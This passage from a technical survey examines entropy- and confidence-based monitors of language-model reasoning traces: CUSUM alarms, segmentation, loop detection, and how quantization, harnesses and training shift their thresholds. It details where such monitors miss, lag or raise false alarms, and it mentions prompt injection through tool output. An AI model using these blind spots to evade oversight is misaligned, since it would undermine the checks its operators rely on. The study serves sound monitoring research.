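A monitor has to truncate the distribution similarly when an API returns only the top few log-probabilities. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for measuring how AI agents work, computes entropy from the top $K$ probabilities after rescaling them to sum to one. For the bottom row, this gives 1.05 with $K = 20$ but 0.26 with $K = 5$. Entropy computed this way can't exceed $\log K$, which is 3.0 nats for 20 tokens and 1.6 for five.

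The limit also changes over time. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide, sets a maximum of five top tokens per position, while a user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* gives an example that requests 20 from the later model GPT-4.1 nano. A threshold set on a series computed from five tokens would be unreliable on one computed from 20, and vice versa.

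Log-probabilities are harder to obtain from reasoning models. A user in the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* obtained them with reasoning effort set to "none", which leaves no reasoning to segment. Even with that setting, the list of log-probabilities was empty when the user asked for the answer in a fixed format. OpenAI's *model guidance* rules out the "none" setting for the newer GPT-6.1 Sol.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary that replaces Claude's raw reasoning, and Claude 5 and later models omit even the summary by default. Another, open model could still read the summary and supply probabilities, but those probabilities would measure how predictable the summary's wording is. The summary may also merge several steps or drop a "Wait", which would remove the boundary an algorithm was supposed to find.

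### What training does to the level and the spikes

When Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, entropy rose most at positions where it was already high and hardly changed where it was low. The peaks in entropy may therefore stay in the same places after training, even though a threshold set beforehand to detect them no longer fits.

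Other training runs raised or lowered overall entropy. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that entropy collapsed under a standard training method and rose sharply when the method also rewarded high entropy. Two versions of one base model could therefore need very different settings.

Average entropy and the peaks can also move in opposite directions. In the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), about a model that reasons over images, average entropy fell steadily between training steps 140 and 220, while tokens with an entropy above 6.8 became more common. If the unit is nats, 6.8 corresponds to an even choice among about 900 tokens, so a series computed from only the top 20 tokens would understate these peaks. Subtracting the change in the average would not correct for this shift.

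The average entropy of a whole trace may fall while the entropy of planning and checking stays the same. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that the largest decreases in entropy in a 7-billion-parameter model came at tokens unrelated to the task.

In the worst case, the contrast in entropy between positions disappears. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a training run that went wrong and left nearly every token with high entropy. By then the model's text was largely meaningless, so it contained few phases.

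### Low-bit copies of the same model

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. A company might calibrate a monitor on the full-precision model and then deploy a 4-bit copy. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *ReQAT* that 4-bit precision tends to flatten the distribution, making the top token less likely and the alternatives more likely. At low-entropy positions, the most likely token almost never changes.

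Entropy can rise considerably without a visible change in the text. If the top token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98 and one other token has the rest, entropy increases by 75%, from 0.056 to 0.098. The model would still write the same token 98% of the time.

The other 2% matters over thousands of tokens. Adding noise to the scores at the 25% of positions with the lowest entropy sharply reduced accuracy on AIME 2025, while the same noise at the 25% with the highest entropy had a much smaller effect. Many low-entropy tokens are digits and operators, so a quantised model probably makes more calculation errors. Its traces may then contain checks and corrections that the original model didn't need, in which case some of the change in the segments would reflect a real change in the reasoning.

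Three of the same researchers found a more complicated pattern in *ReSET* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Low-entropy tokens again became less certain, but where entropy was already above 2 nats in an uncertain step, it tended to fall. It fell, for example, at "Alternatively", a word that often introduces a new approach. The two results are compatible if moderate increases at most high-entropy tokens outweigh the decreases at the highest-entropy ones. Raising the lowest values and lowering the highest would reduce the contrast that a segmentation algorithm depends on.

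*ReSET* also shows why a fixed entropy threshold can fail within a single trace. Average entropy was 0.3 in one step and 0.9 in another, and tokens of the same type had higher entropy in uncertain steps. Some digits in those steps exceeded the threshold of about 0.6 for high-entropy tokens, so an algorithm using that threshold could mistake part of a calculation for a turning point.

One solution is to compare the entropy of each token in an uncertain step with the average for that step. When this rule set the sampling temperature, 4-bit models solved an average of 62.5% of AIME problems, compared with 60.9% with a fixed threshold and 59.9% with no adjustment. These results support judging entropy relative to its surroundings, but they aren't evidence for any particular phase boundaries.

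Quantisation also has no consistent effect on confidence in the final answer. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that 4-bit models were usually slightly less confident, with drops of 10% to 13% for some combinations of model and dataset. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model's average confidence on multiple-choice questions was 0.67 with 8 bits and 0.68 with 4 bits, but its accuracy fell from 48.7% to 35.1%, a decline that a monitor tracking only confidence would have missed. Earlier work reviewed in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that the severity of the shift varied between model families, so a correction for one family may not suit another.

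Quantization may also change the length of the phases. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that models quantized to 3 or 4 bits often write longer traces, with more steps and more repetition, even when they answer correctly. If phase lengths change, a hidden Markov model fitted to the original model's traces would have the wrong transition probabilities for the quantized model, even if the entropy in each state stayed the same.

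### Tools and the software around a model

An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that runs tools such as a search engine or code interpreter and returns their output to the model. Zhou and colleagues recorded token entropy for two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and other expert questions. Entropy often fell after the model received tool output, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Some long trajectories, the complete records of an agent's reasoning and tool calls, had low average entropy but ended in a wrong answer.

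Other studies seem to contradict the fall after tool feedback. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) found that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool call, and more after a search than after running Python code. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that uncertainty is greatest just after successful tool calls. By contrast, *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) associates good tool calls with falling entropy.

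The studies may conflict partly because they measure entropy over different time spans. The curves in *AlphaDiana* begin after the tool feedback, so they would show a fall even if entropy had first jumped above its level before the call. The studies also use different models, tools and ways of computing entropy. A change point at tool feedback would be of little use to a monitor anyway, because the harness already records when each tool returns its output.

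Changing only the harness can reverse the relation between entropy and correctness. Zhou and colleagues tested Gemma on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with questions about images:

| Harness | Average entropy of wrong trajectories |
|---|---|
| none | low in many long trajectories |
| OpenCode | low in many long trajectories |
| OpenClaw | similar to that of correct trajectories |
| ZeroClaw | higher than that of correct trajectories |

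An alarm for high entropy might therefore work under ZeroClaw but miss many of the long failures under OpenCode.

The study also had a language model, GPT-5.6-sol, label the steps of 2,751 trajectories as understanding, planning, reasoning, tool use, verification or finalization. When people labelled 60 sample steps without seeing the model's choice, pairs of annotators agreed only 63% of the time (κ = 0.47). The labelling schemes discussed earlier lack this comparison between people, and the low agreement suggests a limit on how well any algorithm can match human labels. The entropy data and the labels overlap for Gemma on two benchmarks, but the study doesn't report entropy by label.

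### A score of zero on true/false questions

In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect wrong answers by three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On StrategyQA, a set of true/false questions, four scores based on token probabilities (average log-probability, entropy, perplexity and self-certainty) had an F1 of zero for every model. The researchers say the zeros are not an implementation error. They argue that token probabilities look much the same for right and wrong answers to true/false questions, so the tuned threshold flags no traces.

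The numbers don't support this explanation. The Llama model got 41% of the questions wrong, so flagging every trace would have given an F1 of 0.58. A threshold tuned for the highest F1 should therefore have flagged at least some traces. The paper also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of exactly 0.000. This measure needs no threshold, and even the worst possible ranking, with every wrong answer last, would give between 0.17 and 0.24, depending on the model. An error in the scores or their evaluation is therefore more likely than a special weakness on true/false questions.

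The results on the other benchmarks are more useful. For the Llama model, the table compares average log-probability with a rule that flags every trace as wrong. That rule's F1 can be calculated from the share of wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Wrong answers | F1, flagging every trace | F1, average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.8% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| MATH | 65.9% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CSQA | 29.6% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
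| HotpotQA | 82.9% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| MuSiQue | 91.8% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| StrategyQA | 40.9% | 0.58 | 0.00 |

Apart from the zero, F1 ranges from 0.44 to 0.95, but almost all of this variation comes from differences in how often the model was wrong. Average log-probability never did better than flagging everything. These traces had at most 512 tokens, and an average over the whole trace can hide differences between segments. Still, a high F1 on one task is no reason to expect the same threshold to work on another.

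### Refitting and rerunning

Even a modest shift in entropy can make false alarms much more frequent if the old settings are kept. Suppose a new version of the model in the earlier CUSUM example has entropies 0.3 nats lower throughout. With the old distributions and threshold, the average time to a false alarm would fall from roughly 500 steps to under 30.

Each model needs its own thresholds and state distributions, as does each combination of temperature, precision, harness and task type. In *ReSET*, the cut-off for the top 20% of token entropies ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across five models. It was 0.55 for Qwen3-8B, whereas Wang and colleagues found 0.672 for the same model. The two studies used different problems, and *ReSET* took its cut-offs from five problems per model, so the gap could be due to problem type or chance.

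A single long trace can skew a refit. In one group of wrong answers from *AlphaDiana*, 26.7% of steps were verification, but 211 of the 217 verification steps came from one trace. Weighting each trace equally reduced the share to 3.4%. A hidden Markov model fitted to the pooled steps would have based its verification state almost entirely on that trace.

Two tests show how much the segmentation depends on such choices. The first keeps the text fixed, recomputes the probabilities with a slightly different temperature, a smaller $K$ or an 8-bit copy of the model, and segments the trace again with refitted settings. Because the text is the same, boundary F1 and kappa can compare the two segmentations directly. The second test generates new traces under the changed settings. Positions in the new traces don't correspond to positions in the originals, so the comparison has to use phase lengths,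 transition frequencies and agreement with new labels.

Boundaries that move under small changes are poor evidence of phases, but stable boundaries can also be meaningless. For example, cutting every trace into ten equal pieces would pass the fixed-text test perfectly. The reruns therefore need to be compared with the same reference labels and simple baselines as the original segmentation.

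## Can a monitor rely on alarms drawn from confidence?

A segmentation that holds up in every rerun can still be useless for monitoring. A monitor's operator needs an alarm that rarely goes off on good traces and goes off on bad ones early enough to act. The operator also needs to know the alarm's error rate in advance.

### How many alarms are right?

Suppose that 1% of traces are bad, meaning that they end in a wrong answer, an endless loop or a harmful action. An alarm catches 80% of them and also goes off on 5% of the good traces. Out of 10,000 traces:

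| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad traces | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good traces | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are right, or 14%. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of bad traces, $d$ the share of them that the alarm catches, and $f$ the share of good traces that trigger it. For half of the alarms to be right, $f$ would have to fall from 5% to 0.8% with no loss of detection.

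The same alarm has higher precision on a benchmark with more failures. If 10% of traces are bad, 64% of its alarms are correct, and if half are bad, 94% are. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of bad traces in the benchmark.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested such an alarm on competition mathematics. It goes off when the log-probability of the least likely token in any step falls below a set threshold. With the threshold set so that about 30% of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's correct solutions triggered the alarm, it caught roughly half of the wrong ones. A separate model trained to judge reasoning steps caught over 90% of them at the same false-alarm rate.

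Because the Mistral model solved only 26% of the problems, an alarm on every solution would be right 74% of the time, and the log-probability alarms would be right about 83% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the same problems, so with the same detection and false-alarm rates, only 16% of the alarms on its solutions would be right.

### Many checks and few clean traces

A monitor usually checks a trace many times, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates how this adds up when the false-alarm rate is 5% per check. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. If the checks always agree, the chance stays at 5%. For checks on neighbouring stretches of one trace, the chance is between these two cases, so the operator has to measure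 false alarms per trace or per task.

The difference is larger still for a monitor that checks every token. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) studied texts of about 120 tokens and notes that limiting false alarms to 1% of clean texts means allowing only about one per 10,000 tokens. Even when Itkin allowed one per 100 tokens, the detectors still caught only 21% to 40% of the hallucinations (statements that the source material doesn't support). On a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, that setting would produce about 100 false alarms.

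Itkin's best CUSUM detector raised the alarm after 11.5 tokens on average, but that average leaves out the hallucinations it missed. If each miss counts as a delay until the end of the text, the detectors' averages rise to 56–66 tokens. Rescaling the scores made no difference, because it changes the threshold but not how well the scores separate hallucinated text from the rest. The detectors used 33 features, including statistics of the text itself, so confidence alone would probably not do better.

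To set a threshold, the operator takes traces that are known to be good and checks how many would trigger the alarm. Gao calculates how many such traces this takes. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no more than 5%, the operator needs at least 59 independent good traces, none of them above the threshold. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 59 traces without an alarm would be

$$0.95^{59} = 4.8\%$$

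By the same reasoning, a false-alarm rate of 1% requires 299 good traces. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over possible calibration sets and requires as few as 19 traces for a rate of 5%.

These guarantees assume that future traces resemble the calibration traces, and a new model version, temperature or harness can break that assumption. Gao tested activation-based monitors on an agent that read malicious instructions hidden in tool output. One had an AUC of 0.92, meaning a random bad case scored higher than a random good one 92% of the time. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 bad cases. For two related monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%. Confidence scores can have the same problem, because AUC measures ranking across all thresholds and an operator has to choose one.

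### Why centred log-probability fails

CUSUM needs to know what good traces look like. It is tempting to take that standard from the model itself, because entropy is the surprise the model expects at a position and the log-probability shows how surprising the chosen token was. Adding the two gives the difference between expected and actual surprise:

$$D_t = \log p_t(w_t) + H_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the token drawn at position $t$. A monitor could add up these differences and raise an alarm when the sum strays too far from zero. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, show why this doesn't work. The model draws token $j$ with probability $p_t(j)$, so the expected value of $D_t$, given the text so far, is

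$$\mathbb{E}[D_t \mid w_{<t}] = \sum_j p_t(j) \log p_t(j) + H_t = -H_t + H_t = 0$$

The four-token distribution from the start of sentence 4 in the invented trace, with its entropy of 0.852, confirms this:

| Token | Probability | D | Probability × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.70 | +0.495 | +0.347 |
| "Let" | 0.20 | −0.758 | −0.152 |
| "Wait" | 0.08 | −1.674 | −0.134 |
| "Now" | 0.02 | −3.060 | −0.061 |
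| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.000 |

The running sum is a martingale, meaning its expected next value is always its current value. This follows only from the model sampling from its own distribution, so it holds for a wrong calculation as well as for a correct proof. The sum therefore has no tendency to drift when the reasoning goes wrong.

The sum of $D$ does drift if the tokens come from a different distribution than the one the monitor uses. If the model samples at a temperature of 0.5 while the monitor computes $D$ at a temperature of 1, the average of $D$ in the example is 0.37 instead of zero. A steady drift is therefore a sign of mismatched settings or inserted text.

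In a confident loop, the model repeats itself with probabilities close to one, so the log-probability and entropy are both close to zero and the sum hardly moves. When entropy is high, the sum swings widely even if the reasoning is sound.

Ettifouri and colleagues illustrated this with artificial series, 100 for each of four situations. The running sum raised an alarm more often on series imitating healthy text (63%) than on those imitating a confident loop (42%). Their own detector flagged every loop series and no healthy ones. But they built exact repetition into the loop series, and their detector measures exact repetition directly. The test demonstrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how either method performs on real traces.

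### Loops that have already begun

Adding the entropy in $D$ cancels the change that a loop causes, but low entropy on its own does reveal loops. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measured how soon it does so. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A few percent of the responses fell into a loop that lasted until the 4,096-token limit. A language model marked where each loop began, and people checked the marks in the test data.

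One alarm went off when the average entropy over recent tokens was unusually low, and another when the average log-probability was unusually high. The researchers set both thresholds to allow false alarms on 5% of good responses in separate data.

| Model and signal | Loops caught | Median delay after the loop began | First alarm came before the loop | The same for random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
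| Apertus, entropy | 100% | 536 tokens | 11% | 25% |
| Apertus, log-probability | 100% | 400 tokens | 13% | 25% |
| Llama, entropy | 84% | 964 tokens | 12% | 34% |
| Llama, log-probability | 94% | 945 tokens | 10% | 34% |
| Mistral, entropy | 97% | 496 tokens | 8% | 17% |
| Mistral, log-probability | 98% | 347 tokens | 5% | 17% |

Both signals detect most loops, but they give advance warning less often than alarms at random positions would. Confidence rises only once the model starts to repeat an earlier cycle, and the average takes time to reflect the rise.

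AUC does not reflect how late an alarm comes. It was above 0.96 in every row of the table. A rule that flags a response when it reaches the length limit had an AUC of over 0.998 for all three models, even though its alarm comes thousands of tokens after the loop begins.

An alarm delayed by 350 to 960 tokens can still cut a loop short, but it comes too late to prevent one. A reasoning model stuck in a loop might write another 10,000 tokens, and stopping it after 500 would avoid most of that waste.

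In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict loops in reasoning models, using 700 problems that tend to cause them, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. Entropy again collapsed towards zero when a loop began. Just before the loop, sentences starting with high-entropy words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually frequent. So entropy might rise before it falls, but Duan and colleagues didn't test it as a warning signal.

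One loop detector uses activations instead of confidence. A linear classifier scores each sentence by how much its activations resemble those in a loop, and CUSUM adds up how far the scores exceed the average in traces without a loop. The alarm goes off when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of loops of repeated sentences before they began, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also went off on 24% to 34% of traces without a loop. When one sentence above the threshold was enough to trigger the alarm, that rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

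The paper calls these false-alarm rates low, but most alarms could still be wrong where loops are rare. The test set had equal numbers of traces with and without loops. For the smallest DeepSeek model, the monitor caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms on 24% of loop-free traces, so about 76% of alarms on that set would be correct. On a set of graduate-level questions, only 6% of this model's traces contained a loop of this kind. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 16% of the alarms there would be correct.

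The false alarms are also hard to reconcile with how Duan and colleagues describe their threshold. They set it at or above the highest CUSUM score in 50 traces without a loop. If the test traces were similar to those 50, a new trace without a loop would exceed the threshold only about one time in 51, or 2%. Either the test traces were different or the description is incomplete.

### A pilot with 100 problems

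Ettifouri and colleagues tested their own detector on real traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both at 16-bit precision and in a 4-bit copy. The model worked on 100 problems from GSM8K, with at most 2,048 tokens for each. At every token, the detector computes a score between 0 and 1:

$$a_t = \min(1, \; 0.7 r_t + 0.3 u_t)$$

Here $r_t$ measures how much the recent text repeats itself and $u_t$ measures sudden rises in entropy, so most of the weight is on the text rather than on confidence. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) grows when $a_t$ is above a baseline and shrinks when it is below. When the sum reaches the threshold, the software deletes the latest tokens and resumes generation with different sampling settings. After repeated alarms, it also inserts "Wait, let me re-check the previous step."

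The first baseline was 0.15, although the average score in good traces was 0.23. The sum therefore grew in nearly every trace, and the alarm went off in 93% to 95% of them. Ettifouri and colleagues then raised the baseline to 0.41, which 90% of token scores in good traces don't exceed, and applied the detector again to traces written without any intervention:

| | 16-bit model | 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|
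| Bad traces caught | 56% | 46% |
| Alarms that were right | 57% | 61% |
| Alarms that random guessing would get right | 38% | 38% |

The calibrated alarm did clearly better than guessing on these 100 problems, but it went off on about 20% of the good traces, four times the nominal 5%. If only 1% of traces were bad, an alarm that caught 46% of them and went off on 20% of the good ones would be correct in only about 2% of the cases where it went off. The researchers also didn't strictly separate the traces used for calibration from those used for the test.

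Interventions raised the number of correct answers from 68 to 72 for the 16-bit model and from 63 to 69 for the 4-bit copy. Neither gain is statistically significant. For the 4-bit copy, the interventions corrected ten wrong answers and made four correct ones wrong, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 18% of the time. The interventions also used 28% more tokens, and the extra tokens might have helped even without an alarm.

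These gains can't be credited to the calibrated alarm. They seem to come from the first run, since the paper attributes the spoiled answers to that run's indiscriminate interventions. Loops were also rare. Failure to finish was more common, occurring in 49% of the 4-bit copy's wrong answers and 6% of its right ones.

### Going back and trying again

A later study, *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026), used a larger test and a new detector. The detector combines six measurements of each 64-token window, including average entropy, average log-probability and repeated phrases, and compares the window with those at similar positions in reference traces. After an alarm, the software estimates where the trouble began, returns the model to an earlier point and lets it continue under tighter sampling rules.

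The researchers ran a 4-bit copy of the same small model three times on 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and three times on 500 harder ones (Omni-MATH).

| | MATH-500 | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the controller | 54.73% | 16.67% |
| Correct with the controller | 56.40% | 16.60% |
| Correct with interventions at random | 54.60% | 16.93% |
| Traces with an alarm | 22.6% | 4.6% |
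| Extra tokens | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| Alarm threshold | 11.4 | 47.7 |

The gain of 1.67 points on MATH-500 is small but statistically reliable, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 2.80. The controller corrected 53 wrong answers and made 28 correct ones wrong. Random interventions didn't help, but there were fewer than half as many of them. Voting among five complete solutions reached 70.0% in one run but used almost five times as many tokens.

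There was no gain on Omni-MATH, and the fourfold rise in the threshold may be part of the reason. For MATH-500, the researchers chose a threshold at which 3 of 62 good traces triggered the alarm. For Omni-MATH, they set it using 299 of the 300 development traces. The model solves only about 17% of these problems, so most of those traces must have ended in wrong answers, and the threshold kept alarms rare on bad traces as well as good ones. The MATH-500 calibration is also imprecise, because 3 alarms in 62 traces are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 14%.

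The most relevant finding for segmentation is that locating the start of the trouble brought no measurable benefit on MATH-500. Going back to the estimated start gave 56.2% correct answers, while always going back 1,024 tokens gave 56.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The CUSUM reset brought no measurable benefit either, since a version without it also scored 56.2%. The traces had no labels for where the reasoning went wrong, so nobody knows how precise the alarms were or how late they came.

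### Stopping when entropy doubles

*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* uses only token entropy, so it is the closest of these studies to a pure confidence monitor. The monitor divides the average entropy of the last 512 tokens by the average over the whole trace so far. If the ratio is above 2.0 at the end of a step, it ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. The idea is that a model in difficulty keeps writing words such as "Wait" and "But", which raise the recent average.

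If the last 512 tokens contain a share $q$ of all the entropy in a trace of $i$ tokens, the ratio is

$$\text{ratio} = q \cdot \frac{i}{512}$$

Since $q$ can't exceed 1, the alarm can't go off in the first 1,024 tokens. At 5,120 tokens, the window covers a tenth of the trace and must contain more than a fifth of the entropy to set off the alarm. The method is therefore built to detect long periods of trouble late in a trace, not single phases.

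Across eight models, average accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks rose by 3.9 points. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it rose from 67.6% to 75.5%, with 8% fewer tokens. But on graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 24.8%.

Checking the ratio at every token instead of only at the ends of steps lowered the larger model's average by 2.8 points. The paper attributes the drop to interrupted steps. More frequent checks also create more chances for false alarms, which could lower the average too.

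These are the best results here for an alarm based on entropy, but they measure the stopping rule as a whole. Most of the models had a limit of 16,384 tokens, so some of the gain may come from traces that would otherwise have reached the limit without an answer. Stopping the same number of traces at random points would show how much the entropy ratio contributes. The researchers also chose the best window and threshold from several settings they tried on the same benchmarks.

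### How segmentation errors reach the alarm

None of these monitors identifies phases. A monitor that did could apply a different rule to each phase, for example accepting high entropy during planning but raising an alarm for it during computing. Segmentation errors would then cause false or missed alarms.

A missed boundary can suppress an alarm or cause a false one, because it averages two phases together. Suppose the alarm goes off when a computing segment has an average entropy above 0.4. The model does a difficult calculation for 20 tokens at 0.7, then checks an earlier result for 60 tokens at 0.2. With a boundary between them, the calculation triggers the alarm. If the algorithm misses the boundary and labels all 80 tokens as computing, the average is 0.33 and the alarm doesn't go off. If it instead merges 30 tokens of planning at 0.9 with 50 tokens of easy computing at 0.2 and labels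 them all as computing, the average is 0.46 and the alarm is false.

A late boundary delays the alarm. In the worked series, CUSUM detected the drop at the third step after the change. If each step is a sentence of 20 tokens, the monitor would apply the old phase's rule for about 60 tokens too long. Most planning and backtracking phases are shorter than that, so the phase could end before the monitor switched to the right rule.

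When the algorithm mislabels a segment, the monitor applies the wrong rule, and even rare mistakes can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose there are 300 planning segments and 700 computing segments, and high entropy triggers an alarm only in segments labeled computing. The algorithm labels every computing segment correctly, and the 14 that are in trouble trigger alarms. But it also labels 10% of the planning segments as computing. If 70% of planning segments have high entropy, 21 of the 30 mislabeled ones trigger false alarms. Only 14 of the 35 alarms are correct, although the algorithm labeled 97% of all segments correctly.

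Such errors may also be most common in traces that are going wrong, where they do the most harm. An algorithm fitted to ordinary traces learns the patterns of ordinary planning and computing, and a trace that is going wrong may not match either.

### What an error costs

The operator can decide whether an alarm is worth acting on by comparing two quantities: the benefit $B$ of acting on a right alarm and the cost $C$ of acting on a false one. Acting pays off on average if

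$$\text{precision} > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

With the 14% precision of the opening example, the benefit has to be more than about six times the cost.

When a monitor is used only to stop reasoning early, most of its mistakes do little harm. A missed alarm wastes tokens, and a false one may lose a correct answer, as sometimes happened when Xu and colleagues ended traces after a drop in answer entropy. The operator can measure both effects on questions with known answers and turn the method off if it doesn't help. Such a monitor doesn't need to recover phases, as long as it improves the balance between accuracy and token use.

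Alarms can be useful for choosing passages for people to review even if many of them are false. In the opening example, reviewers who read the 575 flagged traces would find 80 of the 100 bad ones, while 575 traces picked at random would contain about six bad ones. A late boundary does little harm if the reviewers also see the preceding text. But reviewers who read only flagged traces would miss the other 20 bad ones, and confidently wrong traces with low entropy could be common among them. Reviewers could estimate how many bad traces the alarm misses by also reading a random sample of unflagged ones.

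Blocking an action demands much more of an alarm than flagging it for review. If the same alarm were used to stop an agent from deleting files or sending payments, about six of every seven blocks would be mistaken, and a fifth of the harmful actions would still go through. The alarm would also have to come before the action, so a signal that lags by hundreds of tokens would fail if the agent acted sooner. No study described here reports a confidence alarm with a low enough false-alarm rate and a short enough delay for this use.

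An alarm can still help with blocking if it only triggers a more expensive check. Schirmer and colleagues suggest passing flagged output to a stronger verifier or a person. Suppose a second check catches 90% of the bad traces it receives, wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, and makes its errors independently of the first alarm. Of the 575 flagged traces, it would reject 72 bad ones and about 25 good ones, raising precision from 14% to 74%. It would miss 8 of the flagged bad traces, and the 20 that didn't trigger the alarm would never reach it, so the two checks together would miss 28 of the 100.

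## Do confidence segments tell a monitor more than text or activations?

Dividing a confidence series into segments can't add information about how a trace will end. Let $C$ be the series, $S$ the segments computed from it, and $Y$ the outcome, such as whether the answer is right. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. Its chain rule splits the information in $C$ and $S$ together in two ways:

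$$I(Y;C,S) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;S \mid C) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;C \mid S)$$

Because the series determines the segments, $I(Y;S \mid C)$ is zero. The last term can't be negative, so

$$I(Y;S) \le I(Y;C)$$

Segments computed only from a confidence or entropy series can't contain more information than the series itself, by the data-processing inequality. This holds whether the algorithm is CUSUM, offline detection or a hidden Markov model. An algorithm that averages entropy over sentences also uses the text to find where sentences end, so its segments may contain a little information that the series lacks.

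Segments usually lose information. For example, four tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7 have the same average as four tokens at 0.5. If single spikes often mark mistakes, a monitor that receives only the averages will miss them.

Segments can still help a monitor that has few examples to learn from. Given 200 labelled traces of 10,000 tokens each, a classifier with one weight per position would have to estimate 10,000 weights and would mostly fit noise. A classifier that uses only the average entropy of the last segment would have to estimate only one. A fair test would train one monitor on segments and another on the undivided series, using the same traces, and compare their predictions. Xu and colleagues come closest to this test. Their CUSUM rule kept more accuracy than simpler stopping rules, but they didn't compare predictions with and without segments.

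The inequality also applies to the signals used to compute confidence. Anyone with the prompt, the trace and the model's weights can recompute the activations, which determine the probabilities and hence the confidence. An ideal monitor with the text and the weights would therefore not need to be given the activations or the confidence separately.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much such a monitor can gain. Let $\delta$ be the increase in its accuracy when it has the trace $Z$ as well as the prompt $X$. Then

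$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

The same bound holds if $Z$ is a confidence series or a list of segments, so a signal with 0.005 nats of information about the outcome can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

Real monitors fall short of the ideal when they mispredict what the model will do after a given piece of reasoning or misjudge whether that behaviour is bad. Activations and confidence come from the monitored model, so they might help with the prediction, even though an ideal monitor would gain nothing from them.

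### What the undivided series achieves

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, summarised how uncertainty develops over a trace. For each next token, they computed its entropy, the value $p(1-p)$ for the probability $p$ of the chosen token, and an estimate of how sensitive that probability is to the model's parameters. They computed the same three measures for the final answer. They then reduced each of these six series to five numbers: its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how well a straight line fits it.

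A logistic regression classifier then used the 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right. The table compares its AUC with that of self-certainty, a measure of average confidence, on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems.

| Model | GSM8K, 30 numbers | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, 30 numbers | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
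| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

On GSM8K, the shape of the series clearly helps for four of the five models. The results on ProntoQA are mostly weak, and for Qwen 2.5 the 30 numbers did slightly worse than self-certainty, although the paper says its method matches or beats self-certainty for every model. Classifiers that used only one of the six series reached up to 0.78, so the measures that take more compute seem to add little.

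A more flexible classifier did worse than logistic regression in nine of the ten comparisons, probably because it had too few traces to learn from. This supports the idea that a short summary can help a monitor. But this summary uses early, middle and late averages without change-point detection, so detected segments would have to do better than those averages to be worth computing.

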